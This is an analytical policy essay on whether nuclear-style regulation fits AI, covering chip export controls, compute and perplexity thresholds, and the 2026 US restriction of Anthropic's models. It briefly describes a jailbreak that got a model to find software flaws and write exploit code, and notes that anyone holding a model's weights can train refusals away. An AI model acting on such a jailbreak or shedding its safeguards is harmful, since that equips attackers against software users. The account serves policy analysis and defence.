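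Smith also worries about what AI companies' customers could do with agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves. He argues that an angry teenager could soon use one to order a lethal virus, and asks why the law does not treat agents as weapons. One answer he considers is that cars can also kill crowds, but the public keeps them because the economy needs them. He suspects the real reason is that nobody has yet used an agent for mass murder, and he expects regulation to follow the first attack.

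Thompson mainly predicts what a government would have an incentive to do, and his prediction would hold even if the government were wrong to do it. He comes closer to a recommendation when he says, in substance, that an independent private power is "intolerable", but whether a state can tolerate such a power depends on the state's interests, which can differ from its citizens'. Smith separates prediction from recommendation more clearly. He predicts that companies will have to either submit to the state or try to overthrow it, then says he personally recommends submitting.

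The prediction is plausible, and the government monopoly on atomic energy from 1946 to 1954 is a precedent for it. But the prediction supports a different policy from the one in the numbered argument above. A reactor licence protects people nearby while leaving the plant with its owner. Thompson and Smith care about who controls the technology, and a perfectly safe model in private hands would worry them just as much. Someone who accepts their argument could favour nationalisation, or a defence contract with no conditions attached, without wanting any safety tests.

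It also leaves open which part of the state should be in charge. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Smith quotes, accepted that private firms probably shouldn't set military policy, but thought the government should simply have cancelled the contract. He thought the government attacked private property itself by threatening the company's existence. Nilay Patel, the editor of *The Verge*, called Thompson's column a case for fascism. Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations, on the ground that elected leaders should set defence policy, but noted that Congress had been absent from the affair.

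## Does the comparison hold where regulation depends on it?

Critics of the nuclear comparison usually point out that AI is software, that private companies build it, that it changes within months, and that experts disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz looked at how scholars who use the comparison deal with these differences, and concluded that much of what they take from nuclear history still holds despite them.

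Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that combined terms such as "arms control" or "nonproliferation" with "artificial intelligence", then added items from reference lists. Hatz kept the 43 works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. They cover four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security and strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The work on domestic safety regulation is the newest and the most optimistic.

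Scholars in the review use nuclear history in three main ways. Some borrow its vocabulary. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival states don't bid for dominance because each could sabotage the other's data centres. Others look for warnings. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American superiority, and they expect rivals to view an AI treaty the same way if it froze one country's lead. Still others use the 1940s to show that statesmen once seriously discussed handing a decisive technology to an international body, which makes equally ambitious proposals easier to raise today.

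Hatz's sample partly explains this favourable result, because it excluded works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case. That probably removed some of the people who think the comparison is useless. The conclusion is still right within limits, since people can learn from the Baruch Plan even if AI does not resemble plutonium. But a law based on the comparison needs a closer resemblance, because an inspector who audits material must have something to count, and revoking a licence must end the hazard. Each nuclear instrument relies on particular properties of nuclear technology, and it will work for AI only if AI shares those properties or has a substitute for them.

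### Uranium and chips

Export control and material accounting both depend on an input that is necessary, scarce and hard to replace. Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no such input. Advanced chips come closest. Taiwan's TSMC dominates their production and relies on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, yet smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia's best chips into China. Kahn and Horowitz think that Chinese companies could eventually catch up and that export controls give them a reason to try. They also think an export cartel works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere.

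The contrast slightly overstates how easy uranium is to control. The ore is fairly common, and Kazakhstan, Canada, Australia and Namibia all mine it. Enrichment plants are scarce, but the know-how to build them has leaked. Pakistan built its enrichment programme on centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan took from the Netherlands in the 1970s. More than a dozen countries have enriched uranium at some point, while only a handful of companies can make frontier chips. By that measure, chips are the tighter chokepoint. This is the best reason to think that governments could control AI through hardware even if they cannot control software.

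The scarcity of chips may not last as long as that of fissile material. No advance in bomb design has removed the need for fissile material, but better training methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Kahn and Horowitz accept that export controls can delay competitors, but deny that these controls can prevent the technology from spreading, as nuclear controls try to do.

Dario Amodei and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, have publicly disagreed about how much the chips matter. In January 2026, when the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China, Amodei said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also said the United States was many years ahead of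 China in making chips. Huang called the nuclear comparison "stupid" in a talk at Stanford. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* reports him saying that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics processors and that he recommends them to his family, but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

Huang's answer works against Amodei's wording, because a chip is not a bomb. It works less well against a comparison with enriched uranium, which is also harmless in gram quantities. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made that comparison in *Jensen Huang*, Huang also called it a lousy analogy, and gave the better reason that China can make its own chips.

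They then argued over how much computing power China has. Patel cited estimates that China can produce about a tenth of the computing power that the United States has, because export controls deny it the most advanced chipmaking machines. He added that Huawei's 910C chip has a half to a third of the H200's performance. Huang replied that the Chinese use twice as many chips, that abundant electricity makes up for the chips' inefficiency, and that Huawei had shipped millions of them in a record year. He thought China had already passed whatever threshold Patel was worried about. Patel answered that there is no threshold, and that any additional compute lets a developer train a better model or run more copies of it.

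Patel has the better evidence on whether compute limits Chinese AI companies, since their founders say it is their bottleneck. Huang also had trouble explaining why China would buy American chips if it could do as well without them. He said that buyers take the only choice they have when there is no better one, which concedes that the American chips are better. But if Patel is right that there is no threshold, chip controls can't keep a state from having AI the way denying it fissile material keeps it from having a bomb. With a tenth of the compute, a state would still have AI, only less of it and later. Both executives also have money at stake, since Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use them.

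### What inspectors can find

International nuclear inspection relies on physical traces. Plutonium and uranium emit radiation, and inspectors can wipe a surface with a cloth to pick up particles that show what a plant was enriching years earlier. Chips leave no such traces. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on compute, concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium.

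Large clusters of chips are easier to find. Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The site then needs a substation and 70 megawatts of power, about as much as 50,000 to 60,000 American homes use. Satellites can photograph the building, and utilities know about the load. Baker, whose study of arms-control verification Hatz reviews, thinks checking an AI treaty could become about as hard as verification problems that nuclear inspectors have already solved, provided governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

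An inspector who has located a data centre can't tell from above what it is being used for, because the same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. The inspector would need records from the chips themselves or access to the operator's logs. Companies and governments will resist handing these over because they contain trade secrets and possibly military secrets.

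*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws warnings for AI from arms control and opens with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviet Union would accept only three, and they never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests. AI negotiators would probably reach a similar agreement, one that restricted very large training runs but not smaller ones. Its value would depend on how quickly dangerous work could move to the smaller runs.

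### A reactor and a file

Reactor licensing depends on the reactor staying where it is. When the NRC revokes a licence, the plant shuts down, and building another elsewhere would take years and billions of dollars. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file that a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about thirteen minutes.

Revocation still works for a model that its developer keeps on its own servers. It may work better than for a reactor, since customers everywhere lose access on the same day and there is no spent fuel to manage. For an open-weight model it does almost nothing. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026), a specialist in nuclear politics, quotes with approval a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the nuclear-AI analogy. According to the essay, nothing in the nuclear world is comparable to releasing to the public a powerful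 capability that anyone can use and improve. Gibbons adds that the harm from AI comes later, when people use a released model maliciously. A liability scheme like Price-Anderson would also struggle with this kind of harm, because investigators can trace a radiation release to a plant, but an attacker who runs a modified copy of a model at home may leave no sign of which model it was.

Stealing a model has the same effect as publishing it, so a regulator who licensed only the release of models would also need rules for guarding them. These rules would be closer to the security around bomb material than to the safety rules for reactors.

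Model weights are easy to copy, but running them on a large scale takes many chips, which gives supporters of chip controls a good reply. Dwarkesh Patel argued to Huang that a million automated hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand, and somebody who steals a frontier model but has few chips can run only a few copies. Limits on chips would therefore reduce the damage from attacks that need many copies at once, but they would do little about somebody who wants one long conversation on how to grow a pathogen.

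Chip controls would also matter less if freely available models were good enough for most purposes. Kahn and Horowitz note in AI Frontiers that many advanced models are at least partly open, so anyone can download, copy and modify them. They argue that states will have far less reason to stockpile controlled chips if open models a little behind the frontier can serve most businesses, criminals and armies. Controlling a few leading companies would then not be enough to limit the uses that matter.

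Their argument is weaker for frontier models. A booking site needs a model that answers customers reliably, which doesn't require anything close to the year's most dangerous capabilities. Export controls may therefore delay the spread of the newest capabilities even if they fail to keep useful AI scarce.

### Peaceful and dangerous uses

Nuclear inspectors verify that a state's peaceful material stays in peaceful use. Enrichment level helps them tell peaceful from military uses, since bombs need much more highly enriched uranium than power stations do. But it has never been a perfect guide. Most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade is already done by the time it is fit for a power station, and India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

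No comparable measurement separates a peaceful model from a dangerous one. A model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is useful both to the hospital and to people who want to extort it. Hickey, another scholar in Hatz's review, draws on the Cold War treaty on intermediate-range missiles to argue that governments should work to make permitted and restricted AI systems technically distinguishable. Developers already do a little of this by training models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

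Dwarkesh Patel thinks the search for such a line starts from the wrong comparison. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he argues that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI is closer to industrialisation, which reached every sector through thousands of applications. He applies the logic of Thompson's column to the nineteenth century. If a technology's importance entitled the state to control it, governments could have requisitioned any factory and destroyed any manufacturer that refused their terms. Industrialisation also produced chemical weapons, aerial bombing and the atomic bomb. Free societies responded by banning or regulating particular weapons and uses, and left the rest of industry in private hands. Patel would likewise prohibit specific destructive uses of AI, such as cyberattacks, that would also be crimes if a person committed them.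 He would add laws against government abuse, which he fears more than most supporters of licensing do.

This argument is strong against treating all of AI as a weapon, but less persuasive against licensing a small, dangerous part of it. Governments did more than forbid people to use the worst products of industrialisation. They license explosives, restrict the chemicals used to make nerve gas, and control the materials needed for the atomic bomb, which is on Patel's own list. They regulate inputs in these cases because punishing the user afterwards would be too late. Kahn and Horowitz, who make a similar case in AI Frontiers, propose the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a better model for AI than the IAEA. The FDA requires proof of safety before a drug goes on sale, so their alternative could be nearly as strict as a reactor licence.

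Kahn and Horowitz also argue that the strategic value of having an atomic bomb is close to all or nothing, because even a crude one transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises by degrees as models improve. The Non-Proliferation Treaty can forbid a non-nuclear state to acquire any bomb, but a treaty on AI would have to forbid models above some level, and somebody would have to decide what that level is.

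### The unit of hazard

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for one bomb. These figures rest on the physics of the chain reaction, which dies out if too little material is present. They also involve some judgement, because bomb-makers differ in skill and lose material in manufacture. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium, and a better design needs less. But ten grams is far too little for a nuclear explosion, and inspectors have used the same figures since the 1970s.

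Most AI proposals use training compute instead. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, for example, sets its line at 10^26 operations. Compute is convenient because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an outsider can roughly check it against chips and electricity. As a measure of danger it decays, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If a capability needs C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it needs

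C(t) = C₀ / r^t

If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, one that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, or 27 times fewer. A law that kept its threshold at 10^26 would then miss models as capable as those it was written to cover. If the original training run cost $100 million and the price of computing stayed the same, the later one would cost $3.7 million, which many universities and criminal groups could afford.

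Threefold a year is close to the best-known measurement. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. The estimate ranged from five to fourteen months, a difference that compounds quickly when projected over several years.

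| Years from now | Halving every 14 months | Threefold fall each year | Halving every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 5.1 × 10^24 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 |

"Performance" in that work meant skill at predicting text, and most of the models predate current methods of training models to reason. The research group Epoch AI now makes this kind of estimate with a broader index of capabilities. It compares how fast leading models improve with how much more compute their developers use, and attributes the remaining improvement to better software. Dwarkesh Patel's figure, that a given level of ability becomes ten times cheaper each year, measures cost rather than training compute, so it doesn't belong in the formula.

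A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but it would need to know r, and small errors in its estimate would compound. If it assumed a twofold annual fall when the true rate was fourfold, its threshold would be eight times too high after three years. Lowering the threshold would also extend a scheme designed for half a dozen companies to hundreds, most of them doing nothing dangerous.

Defenders of compute thresholds reasonably answer that new capabilities have usually appeared first in the largest runs, so a threshold at the frontier catches them when they are new and gives society some time before they become cheap. Patel gives the example of Mythos, a model that Anthropic initially restricted to selected American companies so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. This extra time works for software, which people can patch, but much less well for engineered viruses, because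 a year's warning may not be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### Perplexity as a substitute

Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should instead compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or part of one. Its loss is the average of −log p over the test text, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

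According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's models had a loss of about 0.99 at the time of GPT-3.5 and began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. That is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet an agreed milestone.

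Loss has an advantage over compute because the threshold doesn't have to be revised each time pretraining becomes more efficient. A more efficient method lowers the loss further for the same compute, so the developer reaches the limit sooner. One commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred loss for this reason, but doubted that it was quite the right measure for pacing AI.

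Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and is eager to work on shared measures, but he objects to basing a limit on it. Loss describes a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model learns to solve scientific problems and write software as developers reward it for good answers. The Rupture Brief reports from Kaplan's figures that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, a difference that a limit on loss would have missed.

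Kaplan expects developers under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". The limit would also be hard to apply in practice, because each company measures loss on its own private code, so scores of 0.8 at OpenAI and 0.8 at Anthropic are not comparable. A shared test text would solve this only if someone outside the companies kept it secret, because a developer who had the text could train on it.

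Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* quantifies Kaplan's first objection. Among open-weight models trained to reason, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 35 to 75. The result was similar whether he measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. If it carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most cut the pace of progress roughly in half. Ivanov thinks that is far from certain, particularly because developers under a cap would have a strong incentive to look for improvements elsewhere.

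Perplexity fixes one fault of compute as a measure but leaves a serious gap, and it is also harder to enforce from outside. An inspector can count chips without the developer's help, but to know a model's loss, the inspector must have the model or trust the developer's measurement. Kaplan suggests placing outside evaluators inside the companies, while OpenAI's essays name no external verifier.

A third option is to test directly for dangerous abilities, as Amodei's plan would. This comes closest to measuring what the public cares about, but the results can go out of date. An inspector who has weighed and sealed a container of plutonium-239, which has a half-life of 24,000 years, knows what is in it. But a model that fails to design a working cyberattack in March may succeed in June, after further training or with better tools. Any AI regulator would probably have to combine several measures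 and repeat them, which would give officials far more discretion than a nuclear inspector has when weighing plutonium.

### Private companies and single decision-makers

Private control of AI weakens the comparison for fewer of the nuclear instruments than critics suggest. Reactor licensing and the Price-Anderson Act were designed for private companies from the start. Secrecy is the instrument that depended on state control. Congress could make atomic data secret from birth because most of the people who understood them had worked for the government. AI researchers work for companies and universities in many countries and have published much of what they know. A law like the one on Restricted Data would have to close a field that is already open, and it would bind only the Americans in it.

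Gibbons thinks nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, and singles out three areas that other writers have neglected: command and control, safety, and talk of a new Manhattan Project. She finds the comparison partly useful for command and control. The American president can order a nuclear launch alone. The head of a frontier company can likewise make a decision that may eventually harm millions of people, though less directly and more slowly. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans are uncomfortable with that power, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Gibbons sees a similar worry about executives such as Altman.

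Her parallel fits open-weight releases best because, like a launched missile, they can't be recalled. A company that releases a model through its own servers can withdraw it the next day if something goes wrong. The parallel also supports the modest reform of requiring a second signature on a release, from a board or an outside evaluator. This would address the danger of one person deciding alone, without setting up anything like a nuclear regulator.

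People who want the government to move faster often cite the Manhattan Project. Gibbons notes that a congressional advisory commission recommended a similar programme for advanced AI in 2024, and that Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". But the original project made one product for one customer and had a clear test of success, whereas AI companies have millions of customers and no agreed point at which their work is finished. A government that took over that work would also take over a large part of the software industry.

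Patel also objects to state control because several companies can build frontier models. If Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms, the government can contract with a competitor, so it has little need to seize anything. He accepts that this argument would fail if one company gained an insurmountable lead, and says he would then find private control unacceptable. He and Thompson therefore disagree mostly about how competitive the industry will be. Having many developers protects against dependence on any one of them, but it also gives a licensing authority more firms to watch and makes voluntary limits harder to keep.

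### Agreement on the danger

Several works in Hatz's review contrast the shock of Hiroshima with the continuing dispute about AI. Kahn and Horowitz attribute the non-proliferation system to a unique global consensus. There is no such consensus on AI, although prominent people have tried to create one. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) cites a letter in which leading machine-learning scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It also cites Elon Musk's statement that AI is a significantly greater risk than nuclear weapons. Kahn and Horowitz wrote in 2025 that it was still uncertain whether AI's contribution to weapons of mass destruction was real or hypothetical.

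But fear alone did not produce nuclear agreements. The Baruch Plan was deadlocked by the end of 1946, less than a year and a half after Hiroshima, when the evidence of what the bomb could do was still fresh. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature only in 1968, and France and China did not join until 1992. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. They doubt that a similar bargain on AI is likely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

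Domestic licensing has never needed that much agreement. Congress required licences for private reactors fourteen years before the treaty. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), by two specialists in nuclear policy, argues that governing AI at home is both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. A country can start with domestic licensing without waiting for its rivals, but its licences will not bind a developer abroad who publishes a model's weights.

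## What happened when the United States restricted AI models in 2026?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Congress had passed no law on licensing AI, and ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any licensing scheme. The department lifted the restriction after 18 days, but officials continued to decide who could use new models before their general release, under a framework they have refused to publish.

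### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), followed Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Most of the order concerns defending government networks, hospitals and banks against attackers with such tools. Section 3, which deals with the models themselves, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Developers cannot look up the threshold, although officials may share their assessments "as appropriate". The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking would fall below the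 threshold.

Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with the industry. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The public might wait longer. An earlier draft, which Trump had declined to sign, allowed 90 days. Industry representatives had argued that the longer timeline would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

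When the new framework was introduced, the standards agency NIST already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to see major models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The report also notes that developers could decline to take part in the framework.

Section 3 ends with the disclaimer that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The disclaimer limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws, so the Commerce Department's powers over exports stayed as they were. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, observed that the administration could not have created compulsory licensing by executive order anyway, unless it relied on an existing statute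 or got a new one from Congress.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations that use it to defend their software.

Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and their report reached the government. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before letting any foreign person, anywhere in the world, use either model. Lutnick warned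 of criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

Anthropic shut off both models for everyone the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic objected that recalling models on that standard would halt new releases across the industry. It also repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent process set out in statute.

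### How an export rule reached American customers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technical knowledge that have both civilian and military uses. The bureau normally publishes lists of controlled items, but it can also send a single company a private letter, which lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, saying that a particular export now needs a licence. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

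Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows the bureau to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

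An export rule could apply to people inside the United States because of the "deemed export" doctrine, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Under the letter, for example, Anthropic needed a licence before a French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa could use Fable 5, but it didn't need one for her American colleagues. It also needed a licence for its own foreign employees.

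The letter took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality as requests came in, so it could obey only by refusing everyone. Transformer argues that officials knew this, wanted the model off the market for Americans too, and used export law because it was the tool available. That is plausible, given that they had already asked Anthropic to pause the release.

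The legal basis for this was doubtful. The bureau had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress had introduced a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power. The military-intelligence rule also names particular countries, but the letter covered Canadians and Britons as well as Russians.

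The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The government could reply that a rival can "distil" a model by sending it enormous numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, so that access eventually gives away the technology. But in a close parallel under the existing regulations, the bureau does not treat handing over the version of a program that a computer runs as a deemed export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The deemed-export theory is much stronger for Anthropic's own foreign staff who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology.

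### What Anthropic had to change

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, and let the company's foreign staff use it again. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce".

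The technical change was small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic doubts that the jailbreak was dangerous. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, for one of them, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit it. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the code. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards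 and considered both extraordinarily strong. The company had an interest in this conclusion, but its comparison is specific enough for others to repeat. The government has published no analysis of its own.

Anthropic's promises about future models will probably matter more than the classifier. It promised to give the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to let officials test the safeguards as well as the models. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks quickly, set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for its tests. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, because companies and governments had no agreed standard for when to act. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds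 of attack they help with, how easily someone could use them in a real attack, and how easily others could discover them. The Amazon technique would have scored close to zero on the first measure, if Anthropic's tests are right.

### Review and appeal

Anthropic had little formal protection. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary applications for export licences, but they did not have to approve the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). House members had already written to the department on 18 June to ask what legal authority it had and how it evaluated models (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

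Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but nobody had published the standard an application would have to meet. It could also have sued, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of agencies, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, filed a lawsuit making that argument on 23 June. The department lifted the controls a week later, with the case still pending. Anthropic had negotiated instead of suing, and was able to restore its products sooner than a court would probably have ruled.

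When Anthropic lost the right to sell a product already in use, it had no published standard, written reasons or hearing, all of which an applicant for a reactor licence gets.

### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. It had already shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, it released the models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

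The limit lasted twelve days. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

No one ordered OpenAI to do anything, so the case fits the wording of the later voluntary framework. But OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose a product for refusing a similar request. An article in Tech Policy Press also points out that nobody knew when the 30-day period started, on what grounds officials could extend it, or what happened when it ended. It proposes a fixed maximum length, after which the developer may release the model by default.

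### The unpublished framework

A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the administration had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August several companies went to Washington to go over the text, and Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to release it. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting, which also included Meta and Nvidia, had agreed to the arrangement. Smaller laboratories were unhappy because they did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

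On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a group that litigates against abuses of executive power, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text, the legal basis and the names of the participants. It sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) set out the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

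The government refused to release the records in a letter dated 30 October, which the press reported in early November. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. The government had found 30 relevant records, totalling 60 pages, and withheld all of them. However, it had to supply an index describing them, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. For the legal authority, the government pointed to a 24 May draft of the executive order, which includes discussion with Justice Department lawyers, and withheld that too. The final order cites no statute that would let officials hold back a model.

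Among other reasons for secrecy, the government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists. The national security argument is reasonable for the benchmark, because if a test of hacking ability were published, attackers would know what to aim for and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. It is much less convincing for details such as how long a review may last or how a company can contest the result.

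### Releases after the summer

The same index is the best evidence of what happened to later models. Its other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. They run from 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 announcement, to 17 September. The final date may only mark the end of the officials' search, because Protect Democracy had narrowed its request two days earlier. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) also states that new models were going through the secret review in September. In early December, Hashim and colleagues still treated approval before release as the administration's practice.

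After June, it became routine for officials to approve early users model by model, and the companies went along with it. It is harder to judge whether the reviews have become stricter, because the government does not publish how long they take or what it asks companies to change. An is-informed letter is also confidential unless somebody leaks it or the recipient discloses it, as Anthropic did.

### Licensing without published rules

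When the order came out, Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, predicted that its voluntary tests would amount to compulsory approval. On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that his prediction had come true and that the United States now had de facto licensing, meaning that developers needed official approval in practice although no law required it. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

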